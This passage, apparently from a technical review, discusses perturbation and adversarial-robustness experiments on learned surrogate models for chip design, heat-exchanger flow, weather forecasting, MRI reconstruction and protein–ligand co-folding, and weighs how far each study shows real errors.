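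The same move can raise or lower the network's input, depending on how the program draws the box on the grid. The definition in the paper uses a map whose entries are 1 inside the box and 0 elsewhere, and the Holtz and Cheng notation gives this map the same dimensions as the routing grid. If a program gives every tile that the box touches the full density, both tiles' values rise from 0.94 to 4.5. If it weights the density by the share of the tile that the box covers, each tile's value falls from 0.42 to 0.22, because the estimated wire is shorter. Many other nets will usually cover the same tiles, so the relative change in the total is smaller.

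The formula may also explain why random moves have so little effect. RISCY-a has 80,287 nets. If each connected just two cells, a random 1 per cent of the cells would include both ends of only about eight nets. Random moves also widen some boxes and narrow others, so many of their effects cancel. A search can instead choose 224 connected pairs, move the two cells of each pair towards or away from each other, and concentrate on the smallest boxes, where the density changes most.

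A simple remedy would be to extend every bounding box to the edges of the tiles it touches before calculating the density. The box in the example would then measure 4.5 by 2.25 micrometres both before and after the move, and no move within a tile could affect RUDY. Part of the failure may therefore come from a mismatch between this feature and the router, which the network only passes on or amplifies. Holtz and Cheng do not try the remedy, so nobody knows how much accuracy would be lost. RUDY is still in use, for example as an input to *AiEDA*'s predictor.

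### What the guarantee covers

Holtz and Cheng do not report rerunning the router on the altered layouts, so the experiment depends on the guarantee. The guarantee is exact if each cell is a single point, but real cells have width, and wires connect to pins at different places on them. In RISCY-a, the average cell area is about 1.5 square micrometres and a tile covers 5.1, so many cells must lie across a tile border. If the rule constrains only one reference point of each cell, a move could carry some of the cell's pins into the next tile and change the router's task slightly. Running the router on a sample of the altered layouts would show how often this happens.

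The conditions also allow cells to overlap. CircuitNet's layouts fill between 70 and 90 per cent of the available area, so a cell that moves across its tile will often land on a neighbour. A finished chip cannot contain overlapping cells, but placement programs commonly let cells overlap in the early stages and separate them later. The survey *Shift-Left Techniques in Electronic Design Automation* (2025) describes a placement program that uses a convolutional congestion predictor of this kind to guide its moves. Overlapping cells are valid inputs for that use, though some of the altered layouts may not be valid when the predictor is used to check a finished placement.

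Moving a cell by a micrometre or two may change detailed routing even if global routing stays exactly the same, because the move could bring pins too close together or give a wire more room. The survey notes that a placement that is feasible in global routing may be unroutable once the detailed router applies all the design rules. A predictor meant to warn of detailed-routing violations should therefore respond to some of these small moves. The networks in this experiment, however, learned to reproduce the global router's map, so a large response is an error when that map has not changed.

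A layout may also not have a single correct map. *CLDRoute* (2026) points out that most predictors assume one routing outcome per placement, although the outcome also depends on which detours and layers the router uses. If the same router produced noticeably different maps by using different detours and layers, part of a predictor's error would be unavoidable. This could explain some of the error on unchanged layouts, but it can hardly explain a fall in similarity from 0.80 to 0.45 while the reference map stays fixed.

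### Printing defects, with the simulator run again

*Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studied this kind of failure in chip-design software and used simulation to check the correct answers. Holtz and Cheng, who studied a different task, wrote in 2024 that they knew of no earlier work on the subject.

Factories print chip patterns with light whose wavelength is much longer than the smallest shapes, so some patterns come out distorted. A hotspot is a piece of layout that is likely to print badly. Optical simulation finds hotspots accurately but takes too long to run on a whole chip. A trained detector can do a faster first check.

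Liu and colleagues generated 10,403 square clips of layout, each 2 micrometres wide and containing vias, the small plugs that connect one layer of wiring to the next. They simulated printing each clip and labelled it a hotspot if the edge of any via was more than 2 nanometres out of place. They trained two convolutional detectors, one with 9 layers and one with 15, on 8,000 of the clips.

They then tried to make the detectors classify hotspot clips as non-hotspots. Moving a via might change the circuit, so they only added assist features, small rectangles that designers insert to make nearby shapes print more accurately. The rectangles had to be 40 nanometres wide and 40 to 90 nanometres long, at least 40 nanometres from each other and at least 100 from any via. Each clip could have at most 20 added rectangles. These limits follow the design rules for this kind of chip.

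One search used the detector's weights to pick 180 promising insertions at each step and added the best of them. The other used only the detector's output, trying every permitted shape and position at each step and adding the rectangle that most reduced the predicted probability of a hotspot. Both searches stopped when the detector classified the clip as safe. They added an average of four to eight rectangles, covering 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the clip. A single rectangle was enough for 10 to 18 per cent of the clips that passed.

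Assist features exist to improve printing, so some of these additions might have repaired the hotspot, and the detector would then be right to pass the clip. Liu and colleagues therefore simulated the altered clips again. The fuller journal version, *Adversarial Perturbation Attacks on ML-based CAD* (2020), combines the two results into a true success rate, shown in the last column.

| Detector | Search | Hotspots that then passed as safe | Of these, still defective in simulation | Passed and still defective |
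|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 layers | Uses weights | 99.7% | 84.4% | 84% |
| 9 layers | Uses output only | 99.7% | 86.7% | 86% |
| 15 layers | Uses weights | 85.5% | 77.4% | 66% |
| 15 layers | Uses output only | 93.3% | 77.9% | 73% |

Between 13 and 23 per cent of the apparent failures were correct answers, which shows the risk of changing an input and assuming that the right answer stays the same. After correcting for this, each search still made the detector miss most hotspots, using layouts that obey the design rules. These failures are over-sensitivity, because the prediction changed much more than the printing did.

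Liu and colleagues present the searches as tools for a dishonest supplier who wants to hide defects in a circuit block before selling it. But the search that uses only the detector's output is also an obvious way for an honest engineer to automate repairs. The engineer would repeatedly add the assist feature that lowers the predicted risk most, until the detector no longer predicts a defect. For the 9-layer detector, 86.7 per cent of the clips "repaired" this way would still be defective.

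### Whether the detectors were good enough to begin with

Even on unchanged test clips, both detectors were only about 72 per cent accurate and missed more than a quarter of the hotspots. The searches used only hotspots that the detector had classified correctly, so the figures in the table do not just repeat the test error. But an engineer who saw that test score would already have reason not to trust the detector, so the experiment provides little evidence about predictors that score well.

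For this reason Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment on data from a 2012 contest, where their detector recognised 92.7 per cent of hotspots and 98.5 per cent of safe clips. This time they added shapes that print, chosen from four already in the data. The search succeeded on 127 of 164 hotspots, or 77.4 per cent. They had to infer the design rules, and they could not simulate the altered clips because the contest data lacked the optical settings.

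They argue that such small additions are unlikely to have repaired the hotspots. But in their first experiment, assist features covering at most half a per cent of the clip on average repaired up to 23 per cent of the clips that passed. The additions here cover 2.1 per cent, which makes their argument less certain. Even if a quarter of the 127 clips had become safe, though, the detector would still have passed defective versions of more than half of the hotspots. So high accuracy probably doesn't prevent the failure, but confirming this would require recomputed answers, which exist only for the weaker detectors.

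Information lost when clips are compressed for the detectors probably doesn't explain why they miss hotspots. Liu and colleagues trained another detector that received five times as much detail, and the search still succeeded on every clip, with an average of only 2.9 rectangles. Overfitting is also an unlikely cause, because accuracy on training and test clips differed by less than 3 percentage points. The 15-layer detector resisted the searches better than the 9-layer one although their test accuracy was the same, which fits the theoretical result that models with equal scores can make different errors on inputs near the test examples.

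Different detectors also fail on different clips. None of the altered clips that passed the 9-layer detector passed the 15-layer one, and 10.5 per cent of them passed a third detector with 13 layers. A second detector would therefore have caught most of these errors, as long as the search did not take it into account. The study did not test randomly placed assist features, so it does not estimate how often ordinary editing would cause such an error. Retraining on altered examples helped in this study and in Holtz and Cheng's.

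### Changing the features instead of the layout

Xie, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *The Dark Side*, a review of security risks in learned chip-design tools, tested a routability predictor, which estimates where a placement will be hard to wire. They used projected gradient descent to change one of its input maps directly, without producing a layout that matches the changed map. This input map shows the positions of the flip-flops (the cells that store a bit) and of the clock tree (the wiring that brings them their timing signal). In the example they show, the original prediction is close to the correct map, and they call the prediction after the change "almost meaningless".

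The input maps all come from the same layout, so they have to agree with each other. If a search alters only the clock-tree map, there may be no arrangement of cells and wires that produces the resulting combination, and Xie and colleagues did not require one to exist. They also note that a person can see the difference between the two clock-tree maps, and give no error figures. The example shows that the network is sensitive to its input, but not that it would fail on any real design. Holtz and Cheng avoided this problem by searching over cell positions and computing the maps from them, so each altered input at least corresponds to a definite set of positions.

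The review contains a second experiment, in which Xie and colleagues repeated the method of Liu and colleagues on a different collection of clips and succeeded on only 17.1 per cent of them. Their detector was fairly accurate, with an AUC of 0.895, meaning it would rank a random hotspot above a random safe clip about nine times out of ten. The two experiments used different data and detectors, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Liu and colleagues had also found a lower rate on the contest data than on their own, and suggested that the rate depends on how the design rules interact with the particular network. The figure of 99.7 per cent describes one detector on one dataset and is not a reason to expect other hotspot detectors to be equally fragile.

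The two groups also differ on whether a change found on one model works on another. Xie and colleagues expect it to, citing work on image classifiers, and conclude that an attacker could prepare the change on a substitute model. Liu and colleagues tested this on lithography models and found success rates of zero and 10.5 per cent. Their result should count for more here because it comes from chip layouts, though it covers only three similar networks.

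Xie and colleagues consider attacks on congestion and routability predictors less likely than attacks on lithography detectors, because a company runs the former inside its own design process, where outsiders cannot easily alter the input. Deliberate sabotage of a congestion predictor is therefore fairly unlikely, but the company's own placement program could still accidentally produce placements that trigger the same errors.

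### Rewriting a circuit without changing its function

Some chip-design predictors work on a circuit's logic, before layout. This logic is often represented as an and-inverter graph, a network of only AND gates and inverters. Many such graphs can represent the same function, and design software routinely rewrites one into another to reduce area or delay. These rewrites are convenient valid perturbations because an equivalence checker can prove that the old and new circuits give the same output for every input. A rewrite changes the predictor's input far more than moving a few cells does, but the correct prediction must stay the same if it depends only on the function.

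Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitGate*, applied four standard rewriting routines to 20 test circuits. They tested networks that represent each gate as a list of numbers, from which a final step computes the prediction. For gates that compute the same function before and after the rewrite, they measured how similar the two representations were, on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling. Twelve existing networks scored between 0.41 and 0.85, depending on the network and the routine. The researchers' own network, which also receives information about which circuit inputs can affect each gate, scored between 0.79 and 0.88.

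This measures the consistency of a network's internal representations, which are an intermediate stage of its calculation. A network can be consistent without being accurate, so similar representations are not good evidence that its predictions are right. An appendix to the same paper reports the error in predicting how often two gates give the same output, on a scale from 0 to 1. After a rewriting routine called resyn2, a network called GAT has a similarity of 0.62 and an error of 0.37, while another called DeepGate has a lower similarity, 0.43, but a smaller error, 0.21.

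The errors in the appendix are closer to what an engineer would want to know, but they have no comparable baseline. CircuitGate's error is between 0.11 and 0.17 on the rewritten circuits, compared with 0.043 on the full test set of unaltered ones. Rewriting may not explain all of this large gap, because the figures for rewritten circuits come from only 20 circuits, and only from pairs of gates that have a match in all four rewritten versions. Such pairs might be harder to predict even in the original circuits. Zhang and colleagues could settle this by reporting the error for the same pairs before rewriting.

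*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) shows why the comparison should be made case by case. It tested language models that write assertions, which are checkable statements about what a piece of hardware should do. These models are not surrogates, because they do not replace a simulation, but the test is of the same kind. The study rewrote the hardware code without changing its meaning and checked whether previously correct results were still correct. Between 9.7 and 27.0 per cent of them were not, depending on the model and the type of rewrite.

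The average moved in the opposite direction for one model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, whose accuracy rose from 53.9 per cent (159 of 295 items) with the original code to 63.7 per cent (188 items) with the rewritten code. But the rewrite also turned 31 of the 159 correct results into wrong ones, while 60 wrong results became correct. The two averages alone would suggest that the rewrite had helped, and they don't show that almost a fifth of the correct results depended on how the code was written. The errors in the CircuitGate appendix are also averages and could hide the same thing.

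One response is to remove irrelevant differences from the input before the predictor receives it, as extending the bounding boxes to the tile edges would do for RUDY. Doing the same for logic would require a procedure that turns every version of a function into the same graph. *Efficient NPN Classification for Large Functions using Graph Neural Network* (2026) trains a network to recognise functions that differ only in the order or inversion of their inputs and outputs. It treats a perfect procedure as unavailable, so it uses two rewriting algorithms to make the graphs of equivalent functions more alike and relies on the network to handle the remaining differences.

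## Perturbation experiments on flow, weather and image-reconstruction models

The moves that Holtz and Cheng searched over don't change the global router's answer, so any large change in the predicted congestion is an error. In flow and weather models, a perturbation is rarely guaranteed to leave the correct answer unchanged. A faster inflow changes the flow through a channel, and a slightly different atmosphere today can lead to different weather next week. A large change in the prediction may therefore be correct, and checking it usually takes a second calculation.

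### Four networks for the same heat exchanger

In a heat-exchanger study, Roy and colleagues tested four networks that took 102 inputs and were trained on the same 1,236 simulations. When a search could change up to ten inputs, the largest shift in a network's predictions ranged from 37 to 63 per cent across the four networks. When it could change only one input, no prediction shifted by more than 40 per cent.

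The last four columns of the table give the share of the 310 test cases in which the prediction changed by more than 30 per cent.

| Design | Test error | Effective dimension | Search, 1 input | Search, 3 inputs | Search, 10 inputs | Random, 3 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 1.34% | 31.9 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% | 0.3% |
| NOMAD | 1.28% | 31.3 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% | 0.0% |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.52% | 1.02 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 1.9% |
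| S-DeepONet | 1.45% | 4.35 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 1.0% |

Random changes rarely moved a prediction this far, even with 50 tries per test case. But the random trials chose evenly among 102 inputs, and 100 of those are heating values at single points on the wall. The other two are the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and a random choice of one input picks either of them only about one time in fifty. In three of the designs, every successful single change was to one of these two inputs. These are the two settings an operator would vary, so the random trials probably understate how often ordinary use would move the predictions.

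The effective dimension in the table is a measure that Roy and colleagues introduce to explain the differences between designs. Let sᵢ be the sensitivity to input i, meaning how much the whole predicted field changes per unit change in that input. Then

effective dimension = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₂)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₀₂²)

The effective dimension equals 1 if the prediction depends on a single input, 2 if it depends equally on two, and 102 if it depends equally on all 102. A low value means a search needs to change very few inputs. Roy and colleagues prove that the most sensitive input alone accounts for at least 1/√(effective dimension) of the combined sensitivity. This lower bound is 0.48 for S-DeepONet and 0.18 for MIMONet.

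The measure predicts the results well when only one input is changed, as the predictions of the two designs with low dimensions moved most often. It fails when more inputs are changed. POD-DeepONet has the lowest dimension, but its prediction was the hardest to move with ten inputs changed. That prediction depends almost entirely on one input, so the search gains little by changing others. POD-DeepONet also builds every field from 32 fixed patterns, which limits how distorted the field can become. S-DeepONet processes the 100 heating values one after another and is most sensitive to the last few. With three inputs changed, its prediction moved by more than 40 per cent in 77.7 per cent of cases, and no other design's prediction ever moved that far. All four designs approximate the same flow, so their predictions for these inputs cannot all be right. S-DeepONet is the most likely to be wrong,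 because the order in which a network processes the heating values has no physical meaning.

However, the effective dimension describes only the network. If the real flow depends almost entirely on the inlet speed, the correct value is close to 1, and the two designs with values near 32 are reacting to inputs that hardly matter. Roy and colleagues could measure the solver's effective dimension with 103 runs, one for the original case and one for each changed input.

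Roy and colleagues did not recompute the correct field for any changed input, so the reported "errors" set no lower limit on the real error. The percentages also almost certainly refer to scaled outputs, in which each quantity runs from −1 to 1, rather than to physical units. The combined figure covers pressures of about 100,000 pascals and velocities below 10 metres per second. In physical units, a 63 per cent change in pressure would be about 60,000 pascals, but the pressures in the training data span only about 4,000. On the scaled outputs, a fall in pressure from 0.5 to 0.15 is a change of 70 per cent, but it corresponds to about 690 pascals, or 0.7 per cent of the actual pressure.

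The test errors of 1.3 to 1.5 per cent, however, are for unscaled predictions. On validation data, the networks' mean squared error was 0.012 to 0.014, a typical error of at least 0.11 on the scaled outputs. Since scaled values rarely exceed 1, the relative error on that scale would be at least 11 per cent before any perturbation. The rise from about 1.5 to 63 per cent therefore seems to compare two different scales. The differences between the four designs still hold, since all were measured in the same way, but the size of the failure is unknown.

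### Small changes to the start of a weather forecast

A weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and calculates how it will develop. Conventional models solve the equations of fluid motion. Learned models predict the state some hours ahead and use each prediction as the input for the next. Most were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional model.

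In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tested GenCast, a learned Google model that produces a set of possible forecasts. For each of 100 large towns and cities, they chose a random time in 2022 and searched for changes to the starting data that would make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain there two days later.

Imgrund and colleagues used a statistical standard of validity, requiring the changes to each variable to average zero over the globe and stay well within the normal uncertainty of the data. Forecasters combine new observations with an earlier short-range forecast, and the difference between that forecast and the final estimate gives a measure of uncertainty called the background error. The noise in the data could rise by at most 0.25 per cent of this error's standard deviation. At that limit, the predicted wind rose by an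 average of 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6 °C and the rainfall by 221 millimetres in 12 hours. A rise of about 0.08 per cent was enough for an extreme forecast of wind or temperature, and less than 0.05 per cent was enough for rain.

These percentages make the changes sound smaller than they are. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a change with a standard deviation of 7 per cent of the background error raises the total by only 0.25 per cent:

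√(1 + 0.07²) ≈ 1.0025

Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera reran the method in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) and reported the original program's limit as 0.07, which fits this reading. The paper's summary describes the changes as affecting less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, but the search could alter any of the more than five million values in each starting state.

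Even so, 7 per cent of the normal uncertainty is small, and forecasters would have no reason to prefer the original data to the altered version. Imgrund and colleagues applied a statistical test that assumed perfect knowledge of the normal error, and it detected at most 3.1 per cent of the altered states. When they altered the starting data for three past events, GenCast predicted no heavy rain from Cyclone Amphan (2020) in the target area and a different landfall for Hurricane Katrina (2005). For the European heat wave of 2006, it predicted 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which seems physically implausible.

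In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make FourCastNet, another learned model, produce a 24-hour forecast that resembled the weather expected four days after that. In some searches, they allowed changes only to the input temperature near the ground, either worldwide or in a patch over South America. Penalties discouraged abrupt jumps and forecast values outside the range of an ordinary five-day forecast. The worldwide change brought the forecast close to the target. The regional change altered the forecast in the patch, but the temperatures there did not match the target. Arif and colleagues suggest that this is because the model mixes in air from surrounding areas.

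They describe the changes as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. The worldwide change had 0.565 times the overall size of noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the regional change 0.105 times. But the noise covers 20 variables over the whole globe, and the changes cover one. Concentrated on that variable, the worldwide change has a typical size of

0.565 × 0.3 × √20 ≈ 0.76

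standard deviations at each grid point, which is two and a half times the noise. The regional change covers about 6 per cent of the grid points, and the same calculation gives 0.59. Temperature near the ground has a standard deviation of roughly 20 °C over the globe. If FourCastNet's inputs use the customary scaling, these are changes of about 12 to 15 °C, and a starting temperature that far off ought to alter the next day's forecast. The winds and pressures also stayed as they were, although in a real atmosphere they are linked to temperature. This experiment is much weaker evidence of over-sensitivity than the one on GenCast.

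### What the atmosphere would have done

The atmosphere is chaotic, so two almost identical states eventually develop into completely different weather. An accurate model must therefore react to small changes, and some carefully chosen ones should have large effects. Research on weather control has used this property for decades. Ueyama and colleagues describe studies that used conventional models to look for small disturbances that would weaken typhoons or reduce extreme rain.

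Whether GenCast is wrong depends on what the real atmosphere would do from the altered state. Nobody can test that directly, but forecasters can run a conventional model from both the original and the altered state. GenCast's response is probably correct if the conventional model's two forecasts diverge as GenCast's do, and probably an error if they stay close together. In the notation used earlier, the difference between the conventional model's forecasts estimates S(x′) − S(x), the part of the change that is correct.

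Neither study made this comparison. Imgrund and colleagues discuss conventional models only as a check on forecasts of extreme weather. They consider this check insufficient because a forecast that omits a storm would not trigger it, and because the learned model is sometimes right when the two models differ.

Ueyama and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They applied the method of Imgrund and colleagues to all 219 cases of extreme rain in their 2022 data, and the predicted rain in the target areas fell by an average of 95 per cent. In the examples from India and Mozambique, the rain almost vanished while neighbouring areas were unaffected. They consider this unrealistic. The largest changes to temperature and wind were high in the atmosphere, but this kind of rain forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. They also gave the altered states to GraphCast, a learned model with a different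 design. The predicted rain decreased in the Indian and Brazilian examples but not enough in a Japanese one.

The first two findings suggest that GenCast's response is at least partly wrong. The third is ambiguous. A change that worked only on GenCast would suggest a quirk of that network, but one that also works on GraphCast could still depend on a quirk the two share, because they learned from similar data.

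Ueyama and colleagues say that a conventional model would provide a more rigorous test, but they leave that test to future work. They explain that conventional models need a starting state in which winds, pressures and temperatures balance each other, and that an unbalanced change may quickly die away. The steps that prepare data for a conventional model could also remove the change. But if a change dies away in several well-prepared conventional models and produces a hurricane in GenCast, the most likely explanation is an error in GenCast.

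### Disturbances with a known effect

Meteorologists know from theory and many simulations how the atmosphere should react to certain simple disturbances. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) used four of these disturbances to test Pangu-Weather, Huawei's learned weather model. They started from long-term average conditions, which resemble no single day in the training data, and added a local disturbance. Steady heating in the tropics produced the winds that theory predicts near the heating, as well as large waves that spread towards higher latitudes. In another test, a strong enough area of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane, but not if the air was dry.

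Hakim and Masanam judged all four responses physically realistic. The experiments can reveal whether a model responds too little as well as too much, because they require the forecast to change in a specific way. Pangu-Weather's training data contained no such conditions, so its success is strong evidence that it had learned more than typical sequences of weather maps. But tests with four smooth disturbances chosen by meteorologists give little indication of how the model would respond to the worst disturbance that a search could find.

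Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the butterfly effect in its strict sense. In the real atmosphere, very small differences first grow extremely fast in small-scale processes such as thunderstorms, then spread to larger scales. Smaller initial differences grow faster at first. The butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, confirmed this for several learned models and compared them with two conventional ones, the weather model ICON and the simpler climate model PlaSim. After fairly large changes to the starting state, the learned and conventional forecasts diverged in similar ways. After tiny changes, the differences between conventional forecasts grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but those between learned forecasts grew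 as slowly as they had after the larger changes. Learned models are thus under-sensitive to tiny random differences. This is consistent with the GenCast experiment, which used larger changes chosen by a search.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. They tested this on a standard mathematical model, Lorenz 96, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well but lacked the butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step closely reproduced it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate.

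The official versions of Pangu-Weather follow the same pattern. The version that predicts in 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead but lacks the effect. The version that predicts in one-hour steps responds to tiny changes much more like a conventional model, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Some of this loss may arise because the hourly network runs 24 times for each forecast day and adds a little error each time. The hourly version also produces too much small-scale variation. Still, a developer who chose between the versions by forecast error would pick the 24-hour version, whose response to tiny changes is less realistic.

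Learned models can also do physically implausible things that ordinary scores do not reveal. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to predict the weather backwards, and its predictions remained useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the equivalent forward network. A conventional model run backwards breaks down almost immediately, because friction and mixing destroy information it would need to recover.

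*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four newer models that generate many possible forecasts with the conventional ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF. At scales of about 4,000 kilometres and above, the spread between forecasts grew realistically in all four. At about 400 kilometres, only NeuralGCM started with much less spread than the conventional ensemble. Its spread should have grown quickly but did not. The other three started with about as much spread as the conventional ensemble, so the test could hardly show whether they can reproduce rapid growth from tiny differences. Three of the four models also failed to transfer energy from small to large scales as the atmosphere does, although the amount of energy at each scale looked realistic.

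The comparison covers forecasts from a single date in June 2021. The conventional ensemble starts from many different states, while the learned models start from one state and add randomness internally, so the disturbances do not match. The comparison therefore tests whether the range of forecasts looks realistic, not whether a learned model responds correctly to a given change.

Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, found that one learned weather model failed on inputs that were more accurate than usual. They inserted temperatures and winds from ERA5 into the forecasts of four learned models and checked whether the other variables improved. The other variables gained some of the benefit in all four models, with a measured impact ranging from 20.5 per cent for GraphCast to 52.2 per cent for Prithvi WxC. But GraphCast became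 unstable when they inserted temperatures at all 37 of its height levels. Leaving out the 11 highest levels, in the stratosphere, solved the problem.

GraphCast's instability is striking because each inserted temperature is as close to the truth as ERA5 can supply. The full input is less clearly valid, because it combines correct temperatures with winds and humidities that the model predicted. Forcing one variable can also upset its balance with the others in a conventional model, so running the same insertion in one would show how much of the instability is specific to GraphCast.

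*Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) goes much further by adding random noise as large as each variable's normal variation. Two models, Aurora and SFNO, removed the noise and returned to realistic weather. Pangu-Weather removed much of it but settled into unrealistic patterns, and GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS were severely disturbed. Because no real atmosphere looks like the noisy input, there is no correct forecast for it, so the experiment measures stability rather than error. A model that pulls every input towards familiar weather would do well on this test but might also smooth away a real, unusual feature.

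### The dispute over medical images

Researchers in medical imaging have argued for years about whether learned methods are more fragile than the ones they replace. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures how strongly various patterns of fine and coarse stripes are present in the body, and a computer reconstructs the image from these measurements. Skipping most of the measurements shortens the scan, but many different images then fit the data. Classical methods choose one by a fixed rule. Total variation minimisation, for example, favours images with smooth areas and few edges. Learned methods are trained on earlier images to make this choice.

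The correct answer after a change is easier to establish in image reconstruction than in weather forecasting. Noise in the measurements does not alter the patient's anatomy, so the correct image stays the same. Researchers can also add a detail to a known image and simulate the scan, in which case the correct output is the edited image.

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On Instabilities of Deep Learning in Image Reconstruction and the Potential Costs of AI*, tested six networks for MRI and X-ray tomography. Changes almost too small to see produced severe distortions in several of the reconstructions. Some networks blurred or lost small added details, such as letters and symbols, and some produced worse images when given more measurements. Classical methods produced much better images from the data that had caused the networks to fail.

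This last comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because the search chose the changes to degrade their performance. Liu and colleagues found that chip layouts that fooled one hotspot detector seldom fooled another. Similarly, a classical method may withstand a change designed for a network but fail on a different change.

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks – Robustness Included?*, searched separately for the noise that would most harm each method, including total variation minimisation, a classical method. Standard networks withstood this noise about as well as the classical method did. Adding random noise to the measurements during training helped, which suggests that some earlier failures came from training on unrealistically clean data. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based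 Compressive Sensing*, similarly found that trained networks, untrained networks and classical methods for MRI were all vulnerable to small changes chosen to harm them. All three also lost a similar amount of accuracy when the images came from a different source. The methods with the best overall image quality were also the best at recovering small details.

There is a mathematical reason for expecting any accurate method to have this weakness. Write A for the scanner, which turns an image x into measurements Ax, and R for the reconstruction method. Suppose that R recovers two images, x₁ and x₂, with an error of at most δ each. By the triangle inequality,

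‖R(Ax₁) − R(Ax₂)‖ ≥ ‖x₁ − x₂‖ − 2δ

Suppose two images differ by 1, perhaps because one contains a small lesion, but their measurements differ by only 0.01. A method that reconstructs both images to within 0.1 has to change its output by at least 0.8 between them, so it amplifies the difference in measurements at least 80 times. Noise of size 0.01 can then make the lesion appear or disappear. More stable methods exist, but they have to get at least one of the two images wrong by more than 0.1.

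Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *The Troublesome Kernel*, a reply from the side that first reported the instabilities. They show that methods which perform too well on some images must be unstable and can also invent details. The argument applies whether or not R is a network, so it partly supports Genzel and Darestani. But training rewards a network for recovering details that the scanner barely measures, as long as they are common in the training images. A simple classical rule has less information for filling in missing details, so it is more likely to leave a blur. Two methods may have equal worst-case errors even though one blurs out a lesion and the other draws a convincing false one, and a doctor is more likely to notice the blur.

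Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) prove in *The Difficulty of Computing Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* that, for some reconstruction problems, a good network exists but no training procedure can find it. They also give conditions under which an algorithm can produce a stable network. The remaining disagreement is therefore about how particular networks behave on particular scans. The experiments of Genzel and Darestani make it hard to argue that learned reconstruction is generally more fragile than classical methods.

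### What a conventional baseline adds

Conventional methods can be used to check a learned model's output or to compare the two methods' robustness, and the image-reconstruction dispute shows that these uses are easy to confuse. Running a trusted solver on an input suspected of causing an error shows whether the learned model's output is wrong. Finding out whether a conventional method has a similar weakness takes a separate search for inputs that make that method fail. A learned predictor can be wrong on a particular input without being any less robust than the conventional method.

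The first test would be decisive for the heat exchanger, because the networks' only task is to reproduce the solver. For weather, it would provide strong but imperfect evidence, because conventional models also make errors. Using two or three conventional models would help, because if their forecasts for the altered state agree and GenCast's differs from all of them, GenCast's is probably wrong.

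The second test matters to anyone choosing a tool. Forecasting centres already calculate the fastest-growing disturbances in conventional models to build their ensembles, so researchers could compare the worst cases for GenCast and a conventional model under changes of equal size. The experiments on GenCast show that small, statistically plausible changes can steer a learned forecast, but without this comparison they don't show that a learned forecast is easier to steer than a conventional one.

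The same gap exists in chip design. A designer without a congestion network would not run the full router at every step either. They would probably use a quick estimate such as RUDY, which can also react strongly to small moves. A search for inputs that mislead RUDY might succeed just as often, in which case the networks would share a weakness that engineers already tolerate.

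## Perturbation experiments on molecular and materials models

The experiments on chip layouts and the GenCast weather model looked for predictions that change too much, while experiments on protein models have mainly found predictions that change too little. Models of the forces between atoms can err in either direction, and one of their failures comes from inconsistent training data.

### Predicting a protein and its ligand together

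A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs are ligands, small molecules that fit into a pocket on the folded protein. A co-folding model predicts the shape of the protein and the position of the ligand together, from the sequence of residues and a description of the ligand. The correct answers it learns from are structures measured in laboratory experiments, not the output of a solver.

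The usual test compares the predicted and measured positions of the ligand's atoms. A prediction counts as correct if the root-mean-square distance between them is below 2 ångströms, a little more than the length of a typical chemical bond. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's co-folding model, meets this standard for about 81 per cent of the complexes in one common test set, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier learned method.

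In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on inputs changed in ways that should drive the ligand out of its pocket. They chose the changes from chemical knowledge rather than searching for the most damaging one, so their standard of validity is the expected physical response.

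One detailed case was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues help to hold it in the pocket. Masters and colleagues replaced all 11 residues whose side chains lie within 3.5 ångströms of the ATP, in three different ways:

- Glycine has almost no side chain, so it removes most of the contacts that hold the ligand.
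- Phenylalanine is bulky and repels water, so it fills the pocket with material that ATP should avoid.
- A dissimilar residue turns favourable contacts into unfavourable ones. For example, a small polar serine becomes a large tryptophan.

They measured dissimilarity by the Miyata distance,

distance = √[ (Δp/σₚ)² + (Δv/σᵥ)² ]

where Δp and Δv are the differences in polarity and volume between two residues, and σₚ and σᵥ are the standard deviations of those differences.

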